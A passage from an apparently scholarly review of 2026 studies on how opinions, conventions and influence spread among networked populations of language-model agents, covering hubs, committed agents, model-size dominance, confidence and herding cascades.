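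The model the agents run on can also affect whether opinions move at all. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* used networks that do have hubs, because each new agent was more likely to link to agents that already had many ties. A hundred agents debated whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every part. Half started out strongly agreeing and half strongly disagreeing. Agents running on Llama 3.2 3B mostly drifted toward agreement, quickly if the two camps had many ties to each other and slowly if they had few. Agents running on Gemma 3 4B stayed evenly split for 100 rounds on every network.

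The Gemma agents began to change their opinions only after the researchers told them how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. These runs show that every agent in a network with hubs can keep its original opinion, but the researchers never gave the hubs a distinct opinion, so how much a hub's opinion counts remains untested here.

### Agreeing on a name

Debates are poorly suited to measuring the effect of network position, because the model may already favour one side. The naming game largely avoids this problem. Two agents meet, and each picks a name for something without seeing the other's choice. They score points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last few meetings and uses them to choose the next name. Agents get no reward for agreement across the whole group, but repeated meetings often lead them all to the same name, which researchers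 call a convention.

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had sixteen Gemini 2.0 Flash agents play the game with ten letters as names. In 2,000 trial prompts without history, the model chose each letter about equally often, so no letter started with an advantage. The agents played 432 games on eight networks and remembered their last two, five or ten meetings.

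Every agent had three neighbours, so none had more ties than the others. Some were still central because they linked parts of the network that had little other contact. The usual measure of this is betweenness, which is how often an agent lies on the shortest path between two others.

In all eight networks, agents with higher betweenness matched their partners less often. These bridges did not spread their letter to both sides, which they should have done if central agents steered the group. A bridge meets agents from groups that have settled on different letters, so whichever letter it picks won't match some of them. The effect was smallest with the shortest memory, probably because agents with longer memories remember more of these conflicting meetings.

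The agents' choices fit this account. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that a simple rule described them well: an agent picks the letter its partners have used most often recently. An agent following this rule copies its partners whatever its position in the network. More competing letters also survived in the networks that relied most on bridges. When agents had a memory of ten meetings, these networks settled in 190 rounds, compared with 615 for the more evenly linked networks, but different parts of the network settled on different letters.

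To study real hubs, researchers need far more than sixteen agents. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated between 1,000 and 100,000. Querying a language model for every choice would have cost too much, so they reused behaviour that Flint and others had extracted from four older models: Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Flint and others had given each model a description of every possible memory of up to five meetings, 1,365 in all, and recorded how likely the model was to choose each of two words. The simulated agents looked up these probabilities instead of calling the model. In earlier checks, this method closely reproduced games played by the models themselves.

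The agents played on four kinds of network. In one, any agent could meet any other, and in another, every agent had four ties. In the remaining two, every agent had at least four ties, but the networks differed in how unevenly ties were distributed. In a population of 10,000, the more uneven one averaged 8.6 ties per agent, with hubs that had up to 100, while the nearly even one averaged 4.8.

The experiments tested four models on eleven pairs of words, such as "he" and "she" or "tall" and "short", for a total of 44 combinations. In 42 of them the agents always agreed on a word, and in 40 of those the same word won most runs on every network. The hubs did not change the result, even where they had more than ten times as many ties as the average agent.

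Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. In populations of 100,000, "she" won every run when all agents could meet, but "he" won every run when each agent had four ties. "Tall" likewise lost to "short" on the two sparsest networks. These reversals occurred in the networks with the fewest ties and the smallest differences between agents, so powerful hubs cannot explain them.

Two further pairs, both tested with Llama, often ended in deadlock. With "young" and "old", large populations never reached agreement when any agent could meet any other. They always did on the two sparse networks where agents had similar numbers of neighbours, but not on the network with large hubs. When the researchers reshuffled the agents' neighbours before every meeting, populations on the sparse networks also failed to agree. Lasting contact with the same few neighbours had broken the deadlock, and hubs had not helped.

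Hubs settled sooner than other agents, but their lead was small given how much more practice they had. On the most uneven network, agents with 36 or more ties typically reached a given rate of successful matches in about two-thirds of the rounds that agents with four or five ties needed. If only an agent's own experience counted, the hubs would have needed less than a tenth of the rounds. They had about 8.4 times as many meetings as the less connected agents before reaching the same success rate.

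Reshuffling everyone's neighbours hardly changed the hubs' lead once the population was well on its way to agreement. Hubs settled earlier because they met others more often, and they did not need a stable group of followers to do so. Settling early is different from leading, since a hub may only be the first to learn which word is becoming the most common.

### Agents that never change their word

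The results are very different for committed agents, which in this game always use the same word. Passaro and colleagues started 10,000 agents in full agreement on one word, then replaced some of them with agents committed to the other. They increased the number of committed agents until the convention was overturned in half of the runs. The committed agents' share of the population at that point is the critical mass. They measured it separately with the committed agents at the hubs, at random positions and at the positions with the fewest ties.

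On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 2.6% of agents when they were placed at the hubs, 16.0% when they were placed at random and 34.9% when they were placed in poorly connected positions. The order was the same for every model, word pair and direction of change, apart from ties. Experiments with human groups, which did not vary position in this way, have put the critical mass at about 25%.

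The hubs may owe most of their advantage to taking part in more meetings. For each meeting, the simulation picked a tie at random and had the agents at its two ends play, so an agent with ten times as many ties took part in ten times as many meetings. The hubs with 36 to 100 ties made up 2.5% of the population and had 54.8 ties on average, so they filled about 16% of the places in these meetings. The table gives the same estimate for the other placements, based on the published distributions of ties.

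| Where the committed agents are | Critical mass, uneven network | Their share of places in meetings | Critical mass, nearly even network | Their share of places in meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | about 16% | 6.4% | about 13% |
| Random places | 16.0% | 16% | 12.8% | 13% |
| Places with fewest ties | 34.9% | about 17% | 15.4% | about 13% |

On each network, the committed agents needed to fill nearly the same share of the places wherever they were. These shares are medians over many different conditions, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that a committed hub is powerful in this game because it repeats itself to more agents, not because it has special authority. The agents could not have deferred to a hub anyway, since their memories contained only words and results, not who had used the words.

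This also limits how far the 2.6% applies. A coordinating agent with a hundred contacts would have a hub's reach if it wrote to all of them every round, but not if it could write to only four per round, a limit that the software running the group can impose.

The underlying model's preferences can matter even more than placement. Llama agents usually favoured one word of a pair. On the uneven network, committed agents at random places had to make up a median of 25.6% of the population to overturn the favoured word, but only 0.1% to bring it back once the other word had become the convention. In 15 conditions, all with Llama, the convention collapsed without any committed agents. In seven others, all with the committed agents at the poorly connected places, overturning the convention required the entire population to be committed.

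For some models, conventions were easier to overturn when each agent was connected to only a few others. Phi-4 agents abandoned their favoured word when 28.8% of a fully connected population opposed it, but 12.8% was enough when each agent had four ties. For Llama, the threshold rose from 23.7% to 30.7%. A company that tested its agents only in fully connected groups could therefore misjudge how easily a few agents with fixed positions would sway the rest, and it could not discover that the hubs were the weak point.

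### How much pressure moves an agent

The discussion so far has treated hubs as sources of influence, but they also receive more of it than any other agent. Their response depends on how they weigh their neighbours' choices, which researchers can measure one agent at a time.

*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, an earlier study by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash its previous answer to a yes-or-no question and the percentage of its ten peers that had answered the opposite, then asked for a final answer. Few answers changed when only a small share of peers disagreed. As that share grew past a certain point, the chance of a change rose steeply and then levelled off. This resembles a threshold model with a gradual transition more than it resembles averaging.

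The threshold depended on the model and on the direction of change. Gemini generally changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini did so at 40–50%, so a minority was sometimes enough. On questions about attitudes, Gemini switched from "yes" to "no" once 63% disagreed, but from "no" to "yes" only at 93%. On questions about values, the switch from "yes" to "no" took more disagreement (85%) than the switch from "no" to "yes" (63%).

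The researchers also placed a hundred agents on ten networks and asked them whether they felt positively about green energy because of its financial benefits. For this question, the thresholds were 55% to abandon a "yes" and 95% to abandon a "no". In all but one fully connected network, each agent had 19 ties, so centrality again depended on bridging groups. A random 20% of the agents began with the minority answer, and the researchers ran each case ten times.

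When the minority said "yes", every network became unanimous within about four or five rounds. When it said "no", the outcome depended heavily on the network. A lattice, in which agents have ties only to those nearby, always reached agreement, in 4.8 rounds on average. The two networks designed to have the highest betweenness reached agreement in only 40% and 50% of runs, and took more than 14 rounds when they did. Three others, including the fully connected one, never reached agreement.

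The thresholds explain the fully connected case without assuming that any agent leads. An agent that says "no" sees about 80% of the others disagree, which is less than the 95% it needs to switch. An agent that says "yes" sees about 20% disagree, which is less than the 55% it needs, so neither side switches. If "yes" is the minority answer instead, the agents that say it see about 80% disagree, which is more than 55%, and they soon switch.

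The central agents in the bridged networks may have slowed agreement by standing between groups, much like the unsuccessful bridges in the naming game. But the researchers assigned opinions at random, so the results cannot show whether a bridge's opinion was more likely to win.

These agents all had about the same number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini (2026) varied that number from 1 to 155 in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They showed the small open model Mistral 7B a political post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share the post. They tested each combination 200 times, for four posts about migration, the police and gun rights.

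Agents with more contacts shared a post after a smaller fraction of those contacts had shared it. An agent with 20 contacts had a 50% chance of sharing a post once 28–34% of them (six or seven accounts) had done so. An agent with 152 contacts reached the same chance at 8–12% (about 12 to 18 accounts), whereas a fixed threshold of 30% would have required 46.

This undermines the main reason hubs did badly in Watts and Dodds's threshold simulations, which was that they were hard to switch. Suppose a tenth of a population, evenly spread, has shared a post. An agent with 20 contacts sees about two sharers and almost certainly does nothing, while an agent with 152 contacts sees about 15, which may well be enough to make it share too.

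A hub would therefore tend to join a cascade before most of its neighbours, even if it played no part in starting it, and then expose all of them to the post. Baumann and Starnini ran full simulations with 1,000 agents on a network with strong hubs and on a random network of similar density, starting each cascade from randomly chosen agents. For a post to reach half the population, 5.6–14.7% of agents had to share it at the start on the network with hubs, compared with 5.9–20.6% on the random network, depending on the post. The hubs probably helped by passing on posts that ordinary agents had shared first.

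People do not clearly behave this way. Baumann and Starnini cite research on Skype users in which the fraction of a user's contacts needed to prompt adoption of a service did not depend on how many contacts the user had. On Twitter, well-connected users were less likely to share any given message, because so many messages competed for their attention. The simulated agents saw only one post per prompt, so nothing competed with it. The prompt also instructed each agent to act as a user trying to maximize engagement, which may have made a large number of sharers more persuasive.

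The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was the post supporting gun rights, but at most 23% of the time if it was any of the others. On a sparse network, the gun-rights post could therefore spread from a tiny group of initial sharers without needing hubs.

### When position matters

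Most of these results can be explained if a well-connected position amplifies the influence of an agent that does not update, but does little for one that does. In every meeting of the naming game, each agent can influence the other. A hub that updates therefore has as many chances to be persuaded as to persuade, and its neighbours together carry far more weight in its memory than it does in theirs. A committed hub, which never updates, has the same number of chances to persuade but cannot be persuaded.

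In Golub and Jackson's star network, the hub's influence likewise grows as it gives the others less weight. A committed hub, which gives them none, is the extreme case. The misleading hubs in Liu and colleagues' puzzles were also committed.

The best evidence comes from Passaro and colleagues, who observed the pattern for both committed hubs and hubs that updated, using the same networks and models. But the comparison is not fair, because the committed hubs had their own word to promote, while the hubs that updated began with empty memories, like the other agents, and so had no distinctive opinion for their position to amplify. Yazici and colleagues did give agents different starting opinions, but their networks lacked large hubs. The claim that position does little for an agent that updates therefore rests on two incomplete tests.

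Some results contradict it. The person at the centre of Becker and colleagues' star network steered the group despite revising their own guesses. But that person was everyone else's only source, whereas agents in the naming game had three or more neighbours. In Liu and colleagues' colouring task, groups also did better with stronger agents in the best-connected places, even though those agents responded to their neighbours. A hub in that task has to avoid clashing with many neighbours, so its mistakes cause more conflicts than those of an agent at the edge.

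A group's rules can also give a hub power by letting it make the final decision, even if it updates its view in response to its neighbours. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had seven agents judge whether 448 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes were true. In their star network, six agents sent verdicts to a seventh, which combined them with its own, and its answer became the group's decision. With GPT-4o, the hub was right 77% of the time when it ignored the others' verdicts, 82% when it gave them a modest weight, and 69% when it relied only on them.

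Sharing a post is in between. Baumann and Starnini's agents were asked again each time another contact shared the post, and could change their minds until they shared it themselves. After that, they could not take it back. A hub in such a network is easy to influence at first but becomes a committed agent once it shares, so its position amplifies a choice that its neighbours may have influenced.

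The explanation therefore works best where agents have several sources, can keep changing their minds, and have no member who decides for the group. Even under those conditions, a proper test would move an agent with a distinctive opinion between the hub and the edge of the network, and let it update its opinion in half of the runs at each position. None of these experiments did this, although with the lookup tables Passaro and colleagues used, it would take little compute to run the test with thousands of agents.

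## Experiments on mixed groups: which models the others follow

In most of the experiments on network position, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, so no agent could owe its influence to a better model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed strong and weak models in groups where any agent could meet any other, so all the agents had equal positions. The groups most often settled on the choice that the strongest model had started with, even though the options were meaningless strings of letters.

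### A contest over meaningless labels

The experiment is a version of the naming game. In its main form, 24 agents ran on three models from one family, such as Claude's Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, with eight agents on each model. Each agent's memory held the last 20 labels it had heard. At every turn, the software drew a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker read its memory and chose one of three labels, and the listener added that label to its own memory. The agents earned no points for matching, and their instructions did not mention agreement.

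Before each game, the researchers filled every agent's memory with a single label, a different one for each model. The labels were random strings such as "fmhja", and the researchers rotated them among the models so that no model could win just by having a more appealing label. The agents saw only labels, so they could not argue, and they could not defer to a respected model because they did not know which models the others ran on.

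Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 games with each of seven model families: Gemma 4, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5, whose model sizes are published, and Claude 5, Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, whose sizes are not. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest model's. The largest Gemma 4 model won 78% of its games, compared with the third expected by chance. The smallest models in the Gemma and Qwen families won 7–9%.

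They also ran contests between two models, with twelve agents on each side and a memory of six labels. Each pair of models played 48 games, and each model would be expected to win half of them by chance.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Games won by the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 E4B | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | Qwen 3.5 35B | 83% |

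The winning agents picked up other agents' labels, unlike the committed agents that Passaro and colleagues placed at hubs, which never changed their word. In the games with three models, every agent's memory first filled with a mixture of labels, even if the agent ran on the strongest model. In the games with two models, the larger model's agents also picked up the other label, but they gave up much less of their own.

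A longer memory helped the larger model in the Gemma and Qwen families. Qwen 2.5 32B beat the 14B version in 56% of games when agents remembered six labels and in 92% when they remembered forty. GPT-5 gained nothing from a longer memory against GPT-5 mini. Group size mattered little. The largest Gemma model won more games than either of the others in all sixteen combinations of group size (3 to 24 agents) and memory length (6 to 40 labels), although its share was only 39% in one of them.

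"Strongest" could mean the largest model or the most capable one, and within a family these are usually the same. Minegishi and colleagues partly separated size from capability by mixing three models of similar size from different families. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of games, Qwen 2.5 32B won 36% and Qwen 3.5 27B won 25%. They conclude that no model clearly dominated, and that dominance probably requires a large gap in size or capability. But two of these models do differ greatly in capability: on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2% and Qwen 2.5 32B scores 69.0%. The smallest Gemma 4 model scores about the same as Qwen 2.5 32B, at 69.4%, yet it lost heavily to the larger Gemma 4 model. Benchmark scores therefore look like a poor guide to which model wins this game, though a single three-way contest is weak evidence.

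### Assertion strength

To explain the results, Minegishi and colleagues start with how an agent turns its memory into a choice. An agent that picked a remembered label at random would say each label exactly as often as it appeared in memory. The models instead favoured whichever label was most common in memory. The researchers call the size of this tendency assertion strength, w, and describe it with

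xₖ = mₖ [1 + w (mₖ − Σ mₗ²)]

Here mₖ is label k's share of the agent's memory and xₖ is the chance that the agent says it. The sum over all labels is the share of a typical remembered label. Labels above this share get a boost, and labels below it get a penalty.

Suppose one label makes up 60% of an agent's memory and another makes up 40%. The sum is then 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. An agent with w = 0 says the majority label 60% of the time, one with w = 2.52 says it 72% of the time, and one with w = 3.44 says it 77% of the time. The researchers estimated w = 2.52 for the smallest Gemma model and w = 3.44 for the largest. They replayed each speaker's memory at each turn and compared it with the label the speaker chose, after allowing for a tendency to repeat the latest label heard.

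| Family | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

The next step goes from one agent to the whole group. Minegishi and colleagues borrow the idea of energy from physics and picture the group as a ball rolling downhill. The height of the ground is

E = −½ Σ wₖ x̄ₖ²

where x̄ₖ is the average chance that an agent says label k, and wₖ is the assertion strength of the model that started with that label. The ground has a valley wherever everyone says the same label. At the bottom of it, x̄ₖ is 1 and the height is −wₖ/2. The Gemma valleys are therefore at −1.72 for the largest model, −1.59 for the middle one and −1.26 for the smallest.

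The slope of the ground also gives the speed at which a label spreads:

dx̄ₖ/dτ = x̄ₖ (wₖ x̄ₖ − Σ wₗ x̄ₗ²)

One unit of τ is the time it takes to replace an agent's whole memory, about 20 rounds of 24 turns each. When all three labels are equally common, the right-hand side reduces to (wₖ − w̄)/9, where w̄ is the average of the three strengths. For Gemma, this means the largest model's label gains about 4 percentage points per unit of time, the middle model's gains 1.6 points and the smallest model's loses 6. The advantage is small at first but compounds, because a label spreads faster the more common it is. Chance can still reverse it early on, which is consistent with the largest model losing about a fifth of its games.

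In the three families with published sizes, larger models had higher assertion strength, and in all nine pairs of models from the same family, the one with the higher strength won more games. The changes this explanation predicts from one round to the next correlated with the actual changes at 0.55 to 0.65. But the researchers estimated the strengths from the same games, so the match shows only that the explanation is consistent with them. The method also failed to separate the large and middle models in families available only through companies' online services, such as GPT-5 and Claude.

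A more revealing weakness of the energy formula is that it ties each label to the model that started with it, even after other agents have adopted it. In reality, a large model with a memory full of a small model's label will assert that label just as strongly as it would its own. Minegishi and colleagues tried a version in which each agent's strength counts toward the label it is currently using. This version described the small models' rare wins much better, but it made all the valleys equally deep, so it could no longer predict which model would win. The strong model's advantage probably comes early in the game, while its agents' memories still contain mostly their own label and they keep repeating it.

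The researchers suggest that larger models have higher assertion strength because they are better at in-context learning, which is the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without further training. Earlier research found that larger models are better at this, and picking out the most common label in a prompt is a simple case of it. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the researchers did not measure this skill separately or change it to see whether a model's influence in the group changed too.

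### Confidence among copies of one model

A few agents can dominate a group even when all its members run on the same model. In *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents discuss multiple-choice questions for five rounds, with every agent reading all the others. Each group ran on GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen 2.5 models. The agents in some groups had identical instructions, while in others each agent had its own role (such as a doctor or a careless student), communication style or field of expertise.

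The researchers described each discussion with the Friedkin–Johnsen model of partly stubborn agents. Their version adds a weight αᵢ for the agent's most recent opinion:

bᵢ(t + 1) = θᵢ bᵢ(0) + (1 − θᵢ) [αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)]

Agent i's belief bᵢ gives a probability for each possible answer. Its stubbornness is θᵢ, and the weight it gives to agent j is wᵢⱼ. An agent's influence is the weight of its initial belief in the group's final average belief.

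Bause and colleagues fitted the equation separately for each question and found that an agent could have most of the influence on one question and little on the next. Within a question, one agent or a few usually dominated, and the group nearly always ended in agreement. This resembles a mixture of experts, a machine learning design in which a component called a router sends each input to the part of the system best suited to it. Here the discussion determined which agents had the most influence, without any training to select the best suited ones.

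Confidence was the clearest sign of who would dominate. The researchers computed it from how narrowly an agent's first belief was concentrated:

C = 1 + Σ sₖ ln sₖ / ln d

where sₖ is the probability the agent gave to answer k and d is the number of answers. With four answers, an agent that gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others has a confidence of 0.88. One that gives 40% to its favourite and 20% to each of the others has a confidence of only 0.04. Confidence relative to the second most confident agent in the group was a better predictor of influence than confidence alone. A statistical model that used these measures, along with competence, role or style, and agreement with the rest of the group, picked out the most influential agent about 90% of the time.

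Competence, measured as the probability an agent gave to the right answer, also correlated with influence, but less strongly than confidence did. The two measures overlap, because an agent that gives 95% to the right answer must also be confident. An agent's assigned role also changed how much weight the others gave it. Bause and colleagues think this is because some roles make an agent sound more confident.

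They also report that stubborn agents had the most influence, but part of this result is built into the method. The Friedkin–Johnsen formula for an agent's influence multiplies by its stubbornness, θ, so an agent with θ = 0 has no influence by definition. The finding that agents gave more weight to confident peers is more convincing, because the calculation of that weight leaves out θ. The agents did not show one another their probabilities, so confidence must have had its effect through what they wrote. It is unclear whether a firm tone or a better argument persuaded the others.

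### When following the influential agent helps

For a group to gain from this kind of routing, influence has to reach the agent that knows the answer. Bause and colleagues prove that a group whose influence shifts from question to question beats its best single member on average if

specialization gain + diversity benefit > routing regret

The specialization gain is the improvement from having the most competent agent answer each question, rather than having the best overall agent answer them all. The diversity benefit is the reduction in error from averaging agents' different beliefs. Routing regret is the loss from giving weight to agents other than the most competent one. Similarly, a group can beat an average with fixed weights only if it gains more from favouring competent agents than it loses in diversity by ignoring the rest.

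Whether a group benefits from following its most confident member depends on whether confidence goes with being right. In one hypothetical case, five agents face a question with ten possible answers. Four of them each give 40% to the same wrong answer and 5% to the right one, while the fifth gives 90% to the right answer and spreads the remainder evenly. The plain average gives 32% to the wrong answer and 22% to the right one, so the group errs unless it follows the fifth agent. But if the four lean toward the right answer and the fifth is just as sure of a wrong one, following the fifth leads an otherwise correct group to the wrong answer.

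In the experiments, it did so only modestly. On MMLU-Pro, discussion was more accurate than averaging the agents' first beliefs in all twelve combinations of model and instructions, by between 0.3 and 3.9 percentage points. On a test of everyday common sense, it was better in five, worse in six and equal in one. Many of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Discussion also lets agents read new reasoning and reconsider, so routing may not account for all of the improvement on MMLU-Pro.

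### Specialists and job titles

In *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of specialists behaves differently from a group of identical generalists with different job titles, as it would if the agents' abilities matter. The 48 agents judged medical statements such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". In each of ten rounds, an agent saw how many of its neighbours had agreed, disagreed or been unsure, along with their job titles, and judged the statement again.

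All the models came from the Llama 3 family and had 8 billion parameters, so they differed little in size. One was a generalist, and the other fourteen had extra training in areas such as clinical medicine, chemistry, finance or storytelling. The researchers ran 2,560 simulations on random networks and on more clustered ones, and measured consensus as the share of agents that held the most common view.

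| Group | Change in consensus, random networks | Change in consensus, clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists with random job titles | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Specialists with random job titles | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Specialists thus made the shift in consensus roughly four to six times as large. Giving generalists job titles made them switch positions more, but mostly back and forth, with no statistically clear effect on consensus. Matching the titles to the specialists' training, so that the clinical model was the "clinical physician", made no detectable difference to consensus either.

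The specialists' effect is less impressive than it looks, because their groups had more disagreement to resolve. In those groups, about 70% of agents held the most common view at the start, whereas 65% of the runs with titled generalists began in complete agreement, so agreement could not rise. Even after ten rounds, the specialists agreed less than the generalists did. The specialists' training contributed in large part by making their first opinions more varied.

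Savcisens and colleagues tested whether any specialists became leaders by checking whether an agent's neighbours tended to move in the same direction one round after it did, compared with neighbours in randomly rewired networks. Some agents in the specialist groups had more influence of this kind across many statements, but the identity of the agent explained only 3–6% of the variation. The researchers describe these agents as somewhat like opinion leaders and found no fixed hierarchy of leaders and followers.

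However, this measure counts an agent's influence only when the agent changes its own belief, and it gives the most weight to the agent's largest changes. It would therefore give a low score to an agent that keeps its position while all the others adopt it. Such agents seem to have been the most influential in the label game and the five-agent discussions.

The group's overall mix of opinions was enough to closely reproduce how consensus developed. Adding each agent's identity did not improve the result, although it helped predict individual agents' beliefs in the last round. Polling a group of specialists at the start may therefore be a better way to forecast their conclusion than looking for the leader.

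Mixing different agents may also limit a group's shared errors. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* finds that debate can turn small biases in individual models into a strong collective bias, and that this shift is weaker and more gradual when the agents are diverse. This is compatible with the label game, because a mixed group can be less prone to sudden agreement on a bias and still tend to adopt the strongest model's choice when it does agree.

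### Who gets the work and who gets the replies

Agents that solve a task together also have to decide which pieces of work to take up. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. All the agents in a run had the same model, instructions and tools. They could propose a claim, revise or contradict another agent's claim, merge several claims into one, or delegate part of the task.

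Most delegations led to little further work, but a few set off long chains. The largest chain contained 118 events. The sizes followed a truncated power law:

P(x) ∝ x^(−α) e^(−x/x_c)

Here x is the number of events in a chain, and x_c is the size beyond which chains become much rarer, because context, budgets and the number of agents are limited. For delegation, α was 2.28, so well below the cutoff, a chain twice as long is about a fifth as common. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large events are rare but far more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average.

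Venkatesh and Cui explain these long chains by a rule in which claims that have already attracted work attract more:

P(choose claim i) = xᵢ^β / Σⱼ xⱼ^β

where xᵢ is the number of times agents have already responded to claim i. At β = 1, a claim with ten responses is ten times as likely to attract the next one as a claim with a single response. At β = 0, every claim has the same chance. The data showed a positive β that grew with the size of the group, and the concentration of work was greatest where β was highest. This fits the rule but does not establish why agents return to busy claims. Some claims may attract more work because they concern a harder or more important part of the task.

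The concentration was moderate. The most active tenth of agents did 21% of the work in groups of 32 and 29% in groups of 512. By the researchers' measure, work in the groups of 512 was as concentrated as if about 330 agents had shared it equally. "Intellectual elites" is a strong term for this, but the agents started out identical, so even this moderate inequality must have arisen from chance, position or the course of the work.

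Of the runs with the most intense coordination, 68% failed, so more activity did not mean better results. The failed runs had more contradictions and fewer merges than the successful ones. Venkatesh and Cui then added software that made agents merge their claims whenever disagreement built up too much. Success rates rose by 2–12% in relative terms, and the busiest agents' share of the work fell. A company that sees a few agents doing most of the work could therefore try scheduling regular merges before replacing the model.

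The number of responses a claim draws is still a poor measure of its influence, because agents respond to attack a claim as well as to build on it. *The Spiral of Attention* placed disruptive agents in discussions where an even split would have given each participant 25% of the replies. A Cynic, which expressed emotional negativity, drew 60.8%, and a Contrarian, which raised logical objections, drew 34.4%. The other agents replied to them without adopting their views. The Cynic may still have influenced what the group discussed, since replies to a provocation leave less room for other subjects.

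### Strength, stubbornness or confidence

Strong models, stubborn agents and confident agents are all slower than the others to give up their own positions. This could be why their positions tend to prevail, just as a hub in an averaging model gains influence by giving the others less weight.

Model size alone cannot explain the results of Bause and colleagues, whose agents shared a model within each group, and persuasive writing cannot explain those of Minegishi and colleagues, whose agents exchanged only labels. Both results are consistent with influence coming from agents that are slow to change, but the agents in the two studies were slow for different reasons. A confident agent in a discussion keeps its own answer, whereas a large model in the label game keeps whichever label dominates its memory and will drop its first label once another becomes dominant.

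The other agents also gave more weight to confident ones, which being slow to change position would not by itself produce. In discussions with real arguments, some agents probably lead both because they keep their positions and because they write messages that others find convincing.

Pairing the small Gemma 4 E4B with Qwen 3.5 35B in the label game would directly test whether assertion strength matters more than size or capability. The Qwen model is much larger and scores 85.3% on MMLU-Pro to the Gemma model's 69.4%, but its fitted assertion strength is only 1.55, compared with 2.52 for the Gemma model. The Gemma model should win if assertion strength matters more, and the Qwen model should win if size or capability does. The near-even result between families is slight evidence for assertion strength, because Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B have fairly similar fitted values (3.44 and 3.01)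 despite very different benchmark scores.

### From labels to right answers

In the label game, agents have no good reason to follow one another, so the influence that remains cannot come from knowledge. This makes the game a good model of conventions such as file formats, names and definitions, where often any choice will do as long as all the agents working together make the same one. If a company's agents have to decide whether a "late" delivery means one day late or three, the strongest model's first choice may well become the rule, with little harm.

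On some questions, one agent may have evidence that settles the answer, such as a court record showing whether a supplier has gone bankrupt. Minegishi and colleagues cite research by Batu El and others in which agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. They also cite work by Aneesh Pappu and others in which teams made up of different models did better than their strongest member when agents could easily recognize correct reasoning. When agents could not, plausible but wrong reasoning displaced correct reasoning.

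The label game is therefore most informative about questions that have a right answer nobody in the group can check, such as whether a supplier will fail next year. On these questions, evidence gives agents little reason to prefer one estimate over another, so the outcome can depend on whatever makes an agent hold its position. The strongest model may have the best estimate, but the label game suggests that the group could adopt that model's estimate even if another is better.

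This also complicates the advice to mix models so that their errors differ. Three models may start with fairly independent forecasts but all adopt one model's forecast during discussion. Averaging the forecasts before the agents talk would preserve the benefit of mixing models. If the agents need to talk because they have different information, recording their first answers at least shows how much of the final agreement existed before the discussion.

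An experimenter could test how far a strong model's influence extends to such questions by giving it a wrong starting answer and giving a weaker model the right one. In half of the runs, the weaker model would also have evidence that the others could check. If groups followed the strong model only in the runs without evidence, its influence would mainly help them settle questions they had no way to answer. If they followed it in both kinds of runs, a stronger model could make the group's answers less accurate.

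## Experiments on cascades: early choices, relays and sequential pipelines

In most of the experiments so far, agents could change their answers after reading one another's. In many systems, each agent instead acts once and passes its output to the next. An agent in such a sequence can have great influence just because it acted early, regardless of its model, confidence or number of ties.

### A music market in parallel worlds

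Music Lab is the best-known demonstration of this with people. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) invited 14,341 people to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the song and band names. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with zero downloads and had the same songs and the same kind of listener, so large differences between their charts had to come from chance events that later choices amplified.

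Visible download counts made popular songs more popular and made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Both effects were larger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who saw no counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

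### The same market with language models

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could have learned in training which ones were popular. The agents received only titles and lyrics, and each had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. Each agent saw all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

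For each model, 1,440 agents chose without seeing any counts, and their recommendations measured how much each song appealed to that model. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, the counts appeared next to titles listed in random order, which the researchers call weak influence. In eight more, the titles were also sorted by popularity, which they call strong influence. The experiment used 168,480 agents across all 13 models.

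To measure herding, Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share of the recommendations in a world, pᵢ, with its share among the agents that saw no counts, qᵢ:

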